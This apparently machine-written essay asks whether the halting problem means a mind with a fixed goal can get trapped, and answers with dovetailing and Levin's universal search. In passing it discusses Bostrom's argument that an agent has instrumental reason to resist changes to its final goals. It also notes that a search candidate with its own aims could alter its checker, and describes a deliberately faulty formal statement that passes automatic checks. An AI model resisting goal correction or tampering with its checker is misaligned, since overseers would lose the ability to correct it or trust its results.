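# Universal search and dovetailing as answers to halting-based arguments against stable goals

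## Halting, fixed goals and what it means to keep a goal

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every computer program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. No single program can do this. Some writers argue from this fact that a mind whose goal can never change could start a computation that never ends and have no way out of it, so a mind must be able to drop its goals to keep thinking well. The usual reply is dovetailing, which means running many computations in turns so that none of them blocks the others, while the goal stays the same. Judging either side requires knowing what the halting theorem rules out, which is less than people often suppose, and what it takes for an agent to keep a goal.

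### Programs, runs and the proof

A program is a finite list of instructions, and a run is what happens when a machine carries them out on some input. Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) defined such a machine in a way that the field still uses with small changes. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions (now usually called "states") and a tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square together determine what it does next, which can include writing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing state. A run halts if it eventually stops; otherwise it is a non-halting computation.

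Since the instructions are finite, one can encode them as a single whole number and give that number to another program as input. One can also pause a run and resume it later. Turing imagined a human clerk who does one step at a sitting, leaves, forgets all about it, and later continues from a written note. The note and the tape together determine all the remaining work, so a clerk who keeps both can stop after any step without losing progress.

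*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard proof that no program decides halting. Suppose a program H always finishes and always reports correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We can use H to build a program q that takes the text of any program p and runs H to find out whether p halts on its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever. If H outputs no, q stops. Suppose q is now given its own text. If q halts on that text, H outputs yes, so q loops forever. If q does not halt on it, H outputs no, so q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

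Neither the term nor this proof appears in Turing's 1936 paper, though textbooks usually credit him with the result. Hamkins and Nenu trace the argument to a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis, and *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) largely agrees. Turing did prove a closely related result, that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol.

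The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not make any particular run unknowable. A program could answer only when its answer is correct and otherwise keep searching. The construction of q shows that even this program must sometimes fail to answer. If it replaces H and q is run on itself, either answer would be wrong, so the program never answers and q runs forever. Yet anyone who follows this reasoning, and trusts that the program never gives a wrong answer, can see that q does not halt.

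Special methods can settle whether many programs halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) does this for every Turing machine with five states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape. The proof, which the checking software Coq verified, divides these machines into 181,385,789 cases. The longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Tests that work on large families of programs settled most machines, but 13 needed individual proofs. One of those 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which is too many to run one by one.

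### What waiting can and cannot settle

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can look for an exception. It goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, trying every pair of smaller primes for each number. If some pair adds up to the number (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5), the program moves on to the next even number. If no pair does, it halts. Blanchard and colleagues report a version that fits into a Turing machine with only 25 states, along with a proof in the proof checker Lean that the construction is correct.

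Each test in this program finishes, so the run will reach a counterexample and halt if one exists. If none exists, it will run forever. A question is semi-decidable when some program halts exactly in the cases where the answer is yes. "Is there an even number that breaks Goldbach's rule?" is such a question. So is "does this program halt?", because one can run the program and wait. In both cases, as long as the program is still running, waiting alone can't show whether the answer is no or a yes that will come later. *An intermediate conjecture between Goldbach and Dubner* (2026) still treats Goldbach's statement as unproved, and cites a computer check of the even numbers up to 4 × 10^18. The search up to that point would have looked the same whether the first exception lies just above that limit or doesn't exist.

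The Goldbach machine has a deadline, which is the largest number of steps that any 25-state machine takes before halting. If the Goldbach machine ran past it, it would never halt and the conjecture would be true. But no program can compute such deadlines for machines of every size, since that would solve the halting problem, and the deadline for 25 states is so large that no physical computer could run that long.

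A proof can show that a machine never halts, even though no amount of running it could. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are spread out, also has a corresponding machine, which has 744 states and halts only if the hypothesis is false. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, proved the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof had passed the Lean organisations' checks by the next day. People therefore know that the 744-state machine never halts, without having run it for very long.

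Proof also has limits. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches the possible proofs in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from the ZF axioms alone. A stronger set of axioms could prove it, but that set, if consistent, could not prove its own consistency.

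### Running forever without being stuck

A program that never halts has not necessarily gone wrong. Turing's own machines were meant to run forever, because their job was to print the digits of a real number, and most real numbers have infinitely many. He called a machine circle-free if it goes on producing digits without end and circular if it produces only finitely many, so for him a machine that stopped had failed. As Petzold (2007) explains in *Turing and the Halting Problem*, Kleene later recast the machines to compute a single value and then stop, so that halting counted as success and running forever as failure. The mathematics favours neither convention, and the choice depends on what one wants the machine for.

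Turing showed that a machine can compute pi using the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. Halting is the one outcome that agent should avoid. Anyone who argues that an endless computation is a trap has to explain what is wrong with this one.

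Repetition is also a poor test of whether a program is stuck. The first machine in Turing's paper prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end and keeps passing through the same four states, yet it does what it is meant to do, on fresh tape each time. If the whole situation recurs, with the same state, position and symbols on the tape, the run really is in a loop, and a program that records past situations can detect it. It is harder to detect a program that is stuck but never repeats a situation. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints one more digit whenever it finds another pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). Whether there are infinitely many such pairs was an open question when they wrote. If there are only finitely many, the program eventually prints its last digit and from then on is "computing furiously", in their phrase, as it searches ever larger numbers for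 a pair that does not exist.

Deciding whether a program will keep printing digits forever is harder than deciding whether it halts. If a program halts, running it long enough will show that it does. Watching the digits can't settle whether more will come, because a program may stall after the millionth digit or print another after a long silence. Hamkins and Nenu show that even a program that could look up the answer to every halting question could not decide, for every machine, whether it prints forever. An agent that wants to know which of its computations are still worth running may therefore face a harder problem than the halting problem. But it seldom needs the answer for every possible program, and a short proof is enough to show that the usual ways of computing pi will keep producing digits.

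All of these are questions about what a program does, and a theorem in Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) covers them in general. It shows that if a property of what programs compute holds for some programs and not others, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, or questions with a time limit, such as whether a run halts within a thousand steps, which one can answer by running the program for a thousand steps. It also does not rule out success in single cases, as Rice immediately added: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

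### Objectives and methods

An objective, or final goal, is the standard by which an agent judges outcomes. The agent's methods, its subgoals, and how it divides its time among them can all change while that standard stays the same.

An agent whose objective is to settle whether Goldbach's conjecture is true may search for a counterexample or look for a proof. It may decide that it needs a faster test for primes, work on one for a month and then drop it. It may give the search nearly all of its computing time this year and none the next. Its objective changes only if it begins to count something else as success. For example, 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, in which the two numbers in the sum need only have an odd number of prime factors, rather than be prime. The agent could use ideas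 from this proof and keep its objective, but if it counted the weaker result as completing its task, its objective would have changed.

Bostrom makes the same distinction, and expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. He makes two separate claims about final goals. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for some weak constraints. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and leaves open whether an agent's goal will stay the same over time. If the halting argument worked, it would add a much larger constraint, since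 no highly intelligent mind could have a goal that was beyond revision.

Bostrom's other claim, which he calls goal-content integrity, does concern time. An agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. This reason is instrumental, so it applies even if the agent cares only about achieving its goals and not about keeping them for their own sake. Other considerations can outweigh it. An agent might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will deal with it. It might respond to other people's preferences about what it wants, or have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard a part of its objective that takes a lot of storage and will almost never make a difference. Only the last of these exceptions involves limits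 on computation, and none involves endless computations. Even in the last case, the agent trims its objective because doing so is worthwhile by its current standard.

### What it means for a goal to be stable

An agent can "keep its goal" in several senses, and an answer about one may help little with another. Stability in deliberation means the objective stays the same while the agent starts, suspends and drops computations. The Goldbach agent has this stability if, after it suspends the search and turns to proofs, it still judges its work by whether the conjecture has been settled.

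Stability across self-modification means that the objective survives when the agent rewrites itself or builds a successor. Suppose the Goldbach agent designs a faster version of itself. By Bostrom's argument, it has reason to want the new version to share its objective. To ensure this, the agent has to establish what another program will do, and by Rice's theorem it has no test that works for every design. It may still be able to verify the particular design it has produced.

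Stability in behaviour means that what the system does continues to serve the goal it was given. This is the kind an observer can check, and it can exist without the other two or be missing when they are present. A plain program that prints the digits of pi is perfectly stable in its behaviour, though it weighs no options and contains no standard of success. By contrast, an agent can keep its objective through every decision and every rewrite while its actions stop serving the goal it was given, because its designers wrote the objective down wrongly or because it got stuck on a side problem. A mind caught in an endless computation, if there could be one, would likewise keep its goal, but nothing it did would bring the goal any closer.

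## The argument that a fixed goal can trap a mind

The main advocate of this argument is John K. Clark, who has pressed it for many years on mailing lists about AI and the future. In April 2024 the journal *Science* published an article on AI regulation, which Clark took to recommend a virtual shutdown of research on better AI. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Clark, 2024), he posted the letter he had sent to the journal in response. He wrote that the research would move to a freer country, and that there are theoretical reasons to think nobody can ever be certain that an AI will not take control.

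One of Clark's reasons is that no intelligence, human or machine, could "remain sane" with a top goal that is completely unalterable. He therefore thinks that the three built-in laws obeyed by the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, starting with a ban on harming people, would never work. An unalterable goal might prove impossible or ridiculous, or might trap the mind in an endless loop, so a mind needs to be able to change course. He suggests that this is why boredom evolved. When a train of thought seems to lead nowhere, a bored person gives up on it and thinks about something more promising. He adds that people have no unalterable top goal, not even staying alive.

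This four-sentence part of the letter does not mention Turing. The next paragraph does, but there Clark argues that we have no hope of predicting how a superintelligent computer will treat us, because we cannot predict whether a simple machine that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture will ever stop. This argument concerns what outsiders can predict, whereas the trap happens to the mind itself. Clark's older messages contain the reasoning that connects Turing's theorem to the trap.

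### From Goldbach's conjecture to the trap

Clark was already presenting a large part of the argument in November 1996 on the Extropians list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. In *God*, Clark (1996) said that a being that ran a simulated world on a computer would not fully understand that world. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, the only way to find out what a complicated pattern will do is to run it. Another member, Michael Lorrey, objected that this was a limit of human minds and that they were discussing hyper-beings. Clark answered that it was a limit of any finite being.

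According to Clark, Gödel showed that some problems have no solution that a finite mind can reach, and Turing proved that we cannot pick those problems out, so we cannot just ignore them and work on the rest. Goldbach's conjecture might be one of them. If so, Clark wrote, a billion years from now our hyperintelligent descendants will still be looking for a proof and "still grinding away at numbers" in search of a counterexample, because they can never find out that the work is hopeless.

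Boredom, which was part of Clark's own argument by 2024, first came into the exchange as a joke at his expense. Clark had imagined asking a program whether it would ever stop if it decided to search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. The programmer Hal Finney answered for the program that of course it would, because it would "get bored after only a few numbers" and had better things to do. Clark (1997), in *The Meaning of Life*, replied that Goldbach was just one small example, and that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

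The best-known participant in these exchanges was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *The mathematics of effective perfection*, Yudkowsky (2000) accepted that no computable mind can know itself completely. He imagined an AI that simulates an exact copy of itself and has to say whether the copy will answer "No" to this same question. The copy is simulating its own copy, and so on. Whatever the AI answers, its copy answers too, which makes the answer wrong. If the AI waits to see what the copy does, the copy waits as well, and nothing happens until the outermost AI halts the simulation.

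Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in practice. A smashed glass could in principle reassemble itself, but one would expect to wait far longer than the age of the universe to see it. Similarly, a mind's high-level description of itself could be good enough to keep it sane for an immense time. If the mind kept adding memory, it could make the total chance of an unrecoverable error arbitrarily small, even over an infinite future.

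Clark answered the next day that he did not see how. His reply, *Re: The mathematics of effective perfection* (2000), again uses Goldbach's conjecture as the example. You might find a proof or a counterexample tomorrow, or you might never find either. "You won't even know your task is hopeless", he wrote, so you might keep at it for eternity and make no progress. He also denied that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes, and said that all this would be equally true of a chimp, a human or a transhuman.

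Clark meant this as a point about self-knowledge, since I can't know what I will do if I can't tell what my own search will find. Three days later another member of the list objected, in a second message titled *Re: The mathematics of effective perfection* (2000), that perfect self-knowledge should not have to include answers that take infinite computing power to find. Someone can know the rules of the Game of Life perfectly without being able to say whether an arbitrary pattern will settle down. The writer argued that self-knowledge depends on having an accurate and complete model of one's own present state, and saw no reason why future minds should lack one. This is a good answer on self-knowledge, but it doesn't address the trap, because a mind with a perfect model of itself could still be stuck on Goldbach's conjecture.

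These messages are not about fixed goals, but by October 2009 Clark was arguing on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI, that a fixed goal can trap a mind. In *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, Powell (2009) understood Clark to be worried that a "fixed goal mind" would keep trying the same thing even when this led to a pointless infinite loop, and to believe that a mind with changeable goals would be immune.

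### The argument in steps

Put together, the messages of 1996 and 2000 and the letter of 2024 give an argument like this:

1. Some pursuits never end, and nothing that happens along the way reveals that they never will.
2. No general test can identify all of these pursuits.
3. A mind's top goal might commit it to one of them.
4. A mind that cannot alter its top goal cannot quit a pursuit to which that goal commits it.
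5. A mind in an endless pursuit can do nothing else of any use.
6. So a mind with an unalterable top goal can get stuck forever without knowing it, and only the ability to drop its top goal would protect it.

Turing's theorem supports premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 nearly restates the theorem, but premise 1 needs a further argument, because many endless runs are easy to recognise. Suppose that a mind reasons from a fixed list of axioms that prove only truths, and that these axioms can prove of every endless run that it is endless. The mind could then settle whether any program halts by alternately running the program for one step and checking the next possible proof. Eventually it would see the program stop or find a proof that it never will. Since no program can do this for every case, some endless runs must have no such proof. So for any mind of this kind, there are endless searches that it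 can never recognise as endless.

Clark sometimes moved too quickly from the general result to the particular case of Goldbach's conjecture. Undecidability in Turing's sense applies to whole classes of questions. A single yes-or-no question always has a program that answers it correctly, either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no", though it may be hard to know which. Yudkowsky suggested that Goldbach's conjecture might be a specific problem that no Turing machine could solve. Finney (2001), in *Re: MATH/COMP/PHIL: "Omega Man"*, made the related objection that one can always add the conjecture, or something equivalent, to one's axioms.

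Clark had considered adding Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom in 1996 and thought it too dangerous. If the conjecture is provable, the new axiom is unnecessary. If it is false, the axiom makes mathematics inconsistent. If it is true but unprovable, adding it would be a great idea, but Clark held that nobody could ever know this was the case. Clark was partly right. Ordinary axioms are strong enough to confirm any counterexample by plain arithmetic, so a proof that they cannot settle the conjecture would also show that no counterexample exists, which would prove the conjecture. Nobody could therefore show that the conjecture is true but beyond all proof. They might still show, using stronger axioms, that weaker ones cannot prove it. How much a mind can never find out depends on which axioms it is willing to accept, and Turing's theorem does not permanently fix which ones those are.

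Dan Fabulich raised a separate doubt about premise 2 in December 2000, concerning machines with limited tape. Clark (2000), in *Re: Immortality*, again answered with the Goldbach machine. Powell returned to limited memory in 2009 and quoted Clark's view that if there are limits even with infinite memory, a real computer with finite memory must have them too.

Premise 3 depends on which goals a mind might have. The goal of settling Goldbach's conjecture obviously qualifies. It is less clear how Asimov's laws would, and Clark does not explain, but one can fill in the step. Suppose a robot may act only after establishing that its action will never lead to anyone's harm. A simulation may never settle this, because harm that has not yet occurred might occur later, so the robot would never move. The danger comes from how the goal is worded as well as from its being fixed, since a law that required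 only a reasonable effort, or that covered only the next hour, would not have this effect.

Premises 4 and 5 are about minds, and no theorem about programs establishes them. In the post that Clark was answering, Yudkowsky had already written that anyone who thought a transhuman mind was bound to make insane mistakes at least once a month would have to argue from cognitive science, since mathematics and computer science would not show it.

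The best case for premise 4, that a fixed goal rules out quitting, applies even to an intelligent, flexible mind. At every moment of the Goldbach search, the next number might be a counterexample. If settling the question is all that counts, stopping for good guarantees failure and continuing does not, so stopping never looks better. A time limit doesn't solve this, because any limit the mind can compute will cut off some searches that would have succeeded. An agent might still decide that the odds had become too poor and switch to another approach. But if, as Clark claims, nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes, the agent would have no basis for that decision.

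That claim is much weaker than the theorem it accompanies. Turing ruled out a program that gives the right answer in every case, but he didn't rule out estimates. Clark himself had made one in 1996, when he judged it "very unlikely" that someone would prove Goldbach's conjecture even though it was false. Powell also criticizes premise 4, among other things. Interleaved search is a reply to premise 5, the assumption that one endless pursuit keeps a mind from doing anything else.

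Other writers use the halting problem to argue that AI has limits, without arguing that fixed goals are dangerous. For example, Keller (2026), in *Creativistic Philosophy*, concludes that no algorithm that writes programs on request can be both complete and free of errors, and that no algorithm can check every program against its specification. That argument does not depend on whether the system's goal can change.

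### Impossible, ridiculous and endless goals

Clark's letter names three ways in which a fixed goal might go wrong, and the halting problem bears directly on only one of them.

A goal can be impossible without leading to an endless search. No fraction has a square of exactly 2, and the proof takes a few lines. A mind that had to find such a fraction could learn this in minutes and would not need to keep trying fractions forever. What it did next would depend on whether its standard counted some failures as better than others. If it did, the mind could look for fractions whose squares are ever closer to 2. If only success counted, the mind would have no reason to prefer any action to any other. That may be a miserable position, but it is not caused by the halting problem.

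Some searches would eventually succeed but are just as bad in practice. If Goldbach's conjecture first fails at a number too large for any computer to reach before the stars burn out, a mind committed to finding a counterexample would spend its whole existence searching. Clark's worry applies fully to this case, even though the search would halt in theory.

A goal can be ridiculous only by some standard. An agent that cares only about the digits of pi may look absurd to us, but not by its own standard. To reject its goal as silly, it would need another standard that could overrule the first, and then the first was not really its top goal. Clark may think that any real intelligence has such a further standard. If so, he disagrees with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Turing's theorem doesn't support either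 position.

### Boredom as the way out

A mind that gets bored does not need a general test for whether a search will ever succeed. It quits when it seems to have stopped making progress, so it will sometimes quit too early. In 2000 Clark noted that people had tested Goldbach's conjecture up to about a trillion and that it might fail at a trillion plus two. If it did, a searcher who got bored at a trillion would have quit one step before finding the exception.

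Clark offers the evolutionary story as a guess and cites no evidence for it. Some work on the psychology of boredom fits it fairly well. An article in *Scientific American* argues that autonomous learning agents need boredom, because without it they might be endlessly amused by one stimulus, learn the same fact over and over, or sit idle with no plan for change. It also describes research that tries to build something like boredom into artificial agents. Its argument is based on how boredom helps learning, not on the halting problem.

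Clark also offers as evidence the claim that people have no unalterable top goal. If he is right, people show that a mind can stay sane without a fixed goal, but they can't show that a mind with one would go mad, because no human being has ever had one.

It is also unclear whether boredom changes a top goal. In Clark's own description, the bored person gives up a train of thought. In 2002 he also seemed to want something in an AI to stay fixed. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, quotes him as writing that an AI with the power to improve itself also has the power to destroy itself, so a successful one must be "hardwired at the very lowest level" to feel that some outcomes are good and others bad. Clark added that such an AI would not find matters of its own survival at all boring.

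Perhaps the two positions are compatible. A mind could have many hardwired feelings that pull in different directions, so that none of them acted as a single goal that always won. But if a mind's sense of good and bad is fixed, and it gets bored with everything except what matters most to it, it isn't clear that it can drop its top goal. Yudkowsky complained that nobody in the discussion was distinguishing supergoals (final goals) from subgoals. The distinction matters for premise 4, because a mind that could not change its supergoal might still get bored with any of its subgoals.

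## The reply from interleaved search

A mind can start one computation before it finishes another. This is the usual answer to the fifth premise of Clark's argument, which assumes that a mind in an endless pursuit can do nothing else useful. Turing's clerk, who can stop after any step and resume later from a written note, shows that a computation can be paused. The harder problem is scheduling infinitely many programs when nobody can tell which of them will halt.

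### Taking turns

Suppose the programs form an infinite list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Running each program to completion before starting the next fails if one of them never halts, because the programs after it never start. Giving every program one step before returning to the first also fails, because the list has no end and so no program gets a second step.

Dovetailing avoids both problems by adding one new program each round. Round 1 runs one step of program 1. Round 2 runs another step of program 1 and the first step of program 2. In general, round n runs the next step of each of programs 1 to n, skipping any that have halted.

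Program k therefore takes its first step in round k, its second in round k + 1, and its s-th step in round k + s − 1. Suppose program 3 halts on its fifth step, which comes in round 7. The first six rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 steps. In round 7, programs 1 and 2 each take at most one step before program 3 takes its fifth, so program 3 halts within 24 steps in all, even if programs 1 and 2 never halt. Every other program on the list that halts is also delayed by only a limited number of steps. No one needs to know which programs never halt.

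The delay gets worse as the rounds get longer. Program 3 may take its thousandth step only after about 500,000 total steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a schedule that gives more time to programs near the top of the list. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 3 then runs on every eighth step and takes its thousandth after 7,996 steps. But each program gets only half as much time as the one before it, so program 50 runs about once every 10^15 steps.

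Someone who doesn't know which of two search methods will work better can give each half the time, and will finish in at most about twice the time the better one would take alone. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives the example of searching a tree of options. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying the next, so it can get stuck on an endless branch. Breadth-first search explores all the branches level by level, which avoids this problem but needs much more memory.

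### Levin's search

Leonid Levin published the best-known timetable of this kind in a two-page Russian paper in 1973. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract and thought another of Levin's results more worth publishing. Then Levin ran into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything quickly while he still could. Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the search.

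Levin's search is for problems whose answers are easy to check but may be hard to find. One example is finding two large primes that multiply to a given number, since checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. The search runs all possible programs, gives each program of length l bits a share of the time proportional to 2^-l, and checks every output. One way to do this is in phases. In phase i, the search runs each program of length l ≤ i from the beginning for up to 2^(i−l) steps, including the steps spent checking its output. If an output passes, the search ends. Otherwise, phase i + 1 begins, which doubles the number of steps allowed for each program already included and adds programs that are one bit longer.

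Although there are many long programs, the total number of steps in a phase stays limited if no program is the beginning of another, as with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. If someone tosses a fair coin to produce a string of bits, the chance that the string begins with a particular program of length l is 2^-l. Since no program is the beginning of another, the string can begin with at most one of them, so these chances add up to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality. Phase i runs each program of length l for at most 2^i × 2^-l steps, so the whole phase takes at most 2^i steps. Phases 1 to i together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i = 2^(i+1) − 2 steps.

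Take a 3-bit program that needs 5 steps to produce a correct answer and have it checked. It first runs in phase 3, where it gets only one step:

| Phase | Steps for each 3-bit program | Most steps in the phase | Most steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 62 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 126 |

In phase 6 the program has enough time to finish, so the search succeeds after at most 126 steps. This limit holds even if every other program runs forever.

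The general bound follows in the same way. A program of length l that needs t steps, including the check, succeeds in the first phase that allows it at least t steps. Its allowance doubles each phase, so the first sufficient allowance is less than 2t. Therefore 2^i is less than 2^(l+1) × t, and the total for all phases is less than 4 × 2^l × t. For the program in the table, the formula gives 160, compared with the exact limit of 126.

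The multiplier 4 × 2^l depends on the program's length, not on the size of the problem. If some program can factor numbers very fast, Levin's search is slower by at most a fixed factor, however large the numbers get, even if nobody has ever seen that program. In effect, the search tries candidates in order of their length plus the base-2 logarithm of their running time. For the 3-bit program this is 3 + log 5, or about 5.3, which rounds up to phase 6. Levin notes that it would be a mistake to order by length alone, since a shorter proof may be much harder to find than a longer one.

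Restarting the programs in every phase increases the total running time by no more than a factor of two, because the last phase accounts for about half of that total. Restarting also saves memory, because the search can clear its workspace after each run instead of storing the state of a growing number of paused programs.

### What an extra bit costs

If the program is 100 bits long but still needs only 5 steps, the search succeeds in phase 103, by which time it may have taken up to 2^104 − 2 steps, or about 2 × 10^31. A computer that carried out 10^18 of these steps a second could need 640,000 years. Most useful programs are far longer than 100 bits, since twelve characters of ordinary text already take up 96.

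Every further bit of program length doubles the search time, so the choice of programming language matters. If the language needs ten more bits than necessary to express the right program, the search takes about a thousand times longer. Schmidhuber remarks that a constant above 2^500 makes no sense in this universe, and quotes Levin's joke: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." He compares guarantees that hold up to a constant factor to telling the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final that he was only a constant factor slower than the winner.

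Levin's search supports the reply to Clark by proving that candidates that run forever need not block a good one. It doesn't follow that a mind could rely on blind search to get anything done, because for anyone waiting, a search that would succeed after 640,000 years is much the same as one that is stuck forever.

Nobody knows whether the slowdown has to be this large. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether it could grow polynomially with program length instead of exponentially. Levin asks whether some search algorithm is so fast that no rival is ten times faster, even on a selected infinite set of problems. He suspects that the constants are smaller than people assume. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees but can prove Fermat's theorem, so he thinks they must contain efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing. He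 admits that part of this is "just a feeling".

### Where the objective sits

Schmidhuber defines a problem as a procedure that takes any proposed solution and outputs 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In Levin's search, this procedure, the checker, is the objective. The search starts, interrupts and restarts an enormous number of programs, but the checker is the same in phase 60 as in phase 1. A program that loops forever uses up its share of the time but doesn't affect what counts as success. This is stability in deliberation, and it takes no special effort because the search has no step that changes the checker.

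The guarantee assumes that a candidate program can only return an output. If a candidate had its own aims and could write to the checker's memory, the schedule would not prevent it from altering the checker.

An unchanging checker also preserves any mistake in it. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture in the proof language Lean. The statement required that the sum of two primes minus the target be zero, rather than that the sum equal the target. In Lean's arithmetic for whole numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six automatic checks. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, its sum equalled the target only for 6.

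The checks worked correctly, since the proof did establish the statement as written. A search with this statement as its objective would have kept that objective and finished almost at once, without settling the real conjecture. Karazoupis introduced the error deliberately, so the experiment can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a formal check doesn't protect against them.

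### Goals without a check

Levin's search needs a checkable goal, one for which a procedure that always ends can test any proposed solution. A program's output can be anything, as Hutter points out, so without a test the search would have no basis for choosing between outputs. Schaul and Schmidhuber (2010), in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, describe universal search as the fastest method, up to a constant factor, when all one knows about a problem is a fast way of verifying solutions. A slow check slows the search because checking time counts toward each candidate's running time. A candidate that finds the answer in 5 steps but needs a million more to confirm it counts as taking 1,000,005 steps.

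Because of its timetable, the search can use a slightly weaker check than this definition requires. If a check runs forever on some wrong answers, the phase cuts it off along with the program that produced the answer. The search does need a check that ends whenever the answer is right. Such a check exists for "which of these programs halts?" but not for "which of these programs never halts?"

Many of the goals people worry about are more like the second question. The robot that may act only after establishing that its action will never lead to anyone's harm has no finite test for any action it proposes. Interleaving lets the robot consider millions of actions at once, but it still can't approve any. The goal of printing the digits of pi forever is easier to handle, even though it has no final answer, because one can treat each digit as a separate task with its own check.

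Universal search is also harder to apply when results are slow or depend on chance. An agent can't test a plan by trying it if the results take longer to arrive than the time it has. *Goedel Machines*, which sets out Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites itself, gives this as the reason that universal search does not apply directly to agents that learn from rewards. The design uses proofs about results instead of tests. When results depend on chance, a single success may prove little. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin's search to such tasks, where verifying a strategy is also probabilistic.

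### Goldbach's conjecture from both sides

The agent whose objective is to settle Goldbach's conjecture can have a checker that accepts either an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, or a formal proof, from some chosen set of axioms, that no such number exists. Both checks always end. A program checks a proof line by line, confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines.

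Suppose the agent spends a quarter of its steps testing even numbers in order, a quarter checking all possible proofs in order of length, and the remaining half on other work. If the conjecture is false, the first search eventually reaches a counterexample. If it is true and the axioms can prove it, the second search eventually reaches a proof. If it is true and the axioms cannot prove it, both searches run forever, and the agent cannot prove from those axioms that they will. In all three cases the other work gets half of the steps, so it takes at most twice as long as it would alone.

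Clark's fifth premise is therefore false of this agent, because an endless pursuit takes up only part of its time. The value of the remaining time depends on the objective. If only Goldbach's conjecture counts, computing pi is worth nothing, but a faster test for primes is useful, and so is a third search that uses stronger axioms. The agent can add new approaches for as long as it exists without any of them blocking the others. It may still never succeed and never find out why. At least for a goal like this one, the reply does not refute Clark's claim that someone could work on the conjecture for eternity without knowing the task is hopeless.

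Mathematicians have in effect been running both searches. In the search for counterexamples, one project's program reached its planned limit of 4 × 10^18 on 4 April 2012, according to the project's progress log, *Goldbach conjecture verification*. By May 2013 the project had double-checked the first tenth of that range, and then stopped double-checking. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *GoldbachGPU*, presented open-source software for running the same kind of check on graphics processors.

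In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture. 新智元 reports that someone posed the problem on the forum MathOverflow in 2018. In 2024, Alexander Mangerel proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra's proof, whose first version filled two pages, needed neither that assumption nor the restriction to large numbers. Two months after that proof, according to Yates, Alpöge's work with Claude covered the generalised hypothesis as well as the original one, which would have removed Mangerel's assumption by another route. When several lines of work run in parallel, one sometimes supplies what another is missing. Neither search has yet settled Goldbach's conjecture.

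### Proofs in place of checks

For some well-specified problems, checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. One example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers). The method taught in school takes about 2n^3 operations, and a faster known method takes a multiple of n^2.81. Hutter knew of no quicker way to verify a product than to compute it, so Levin's search, which has to verify an enormous number of candidates, is far too slow for this problem.

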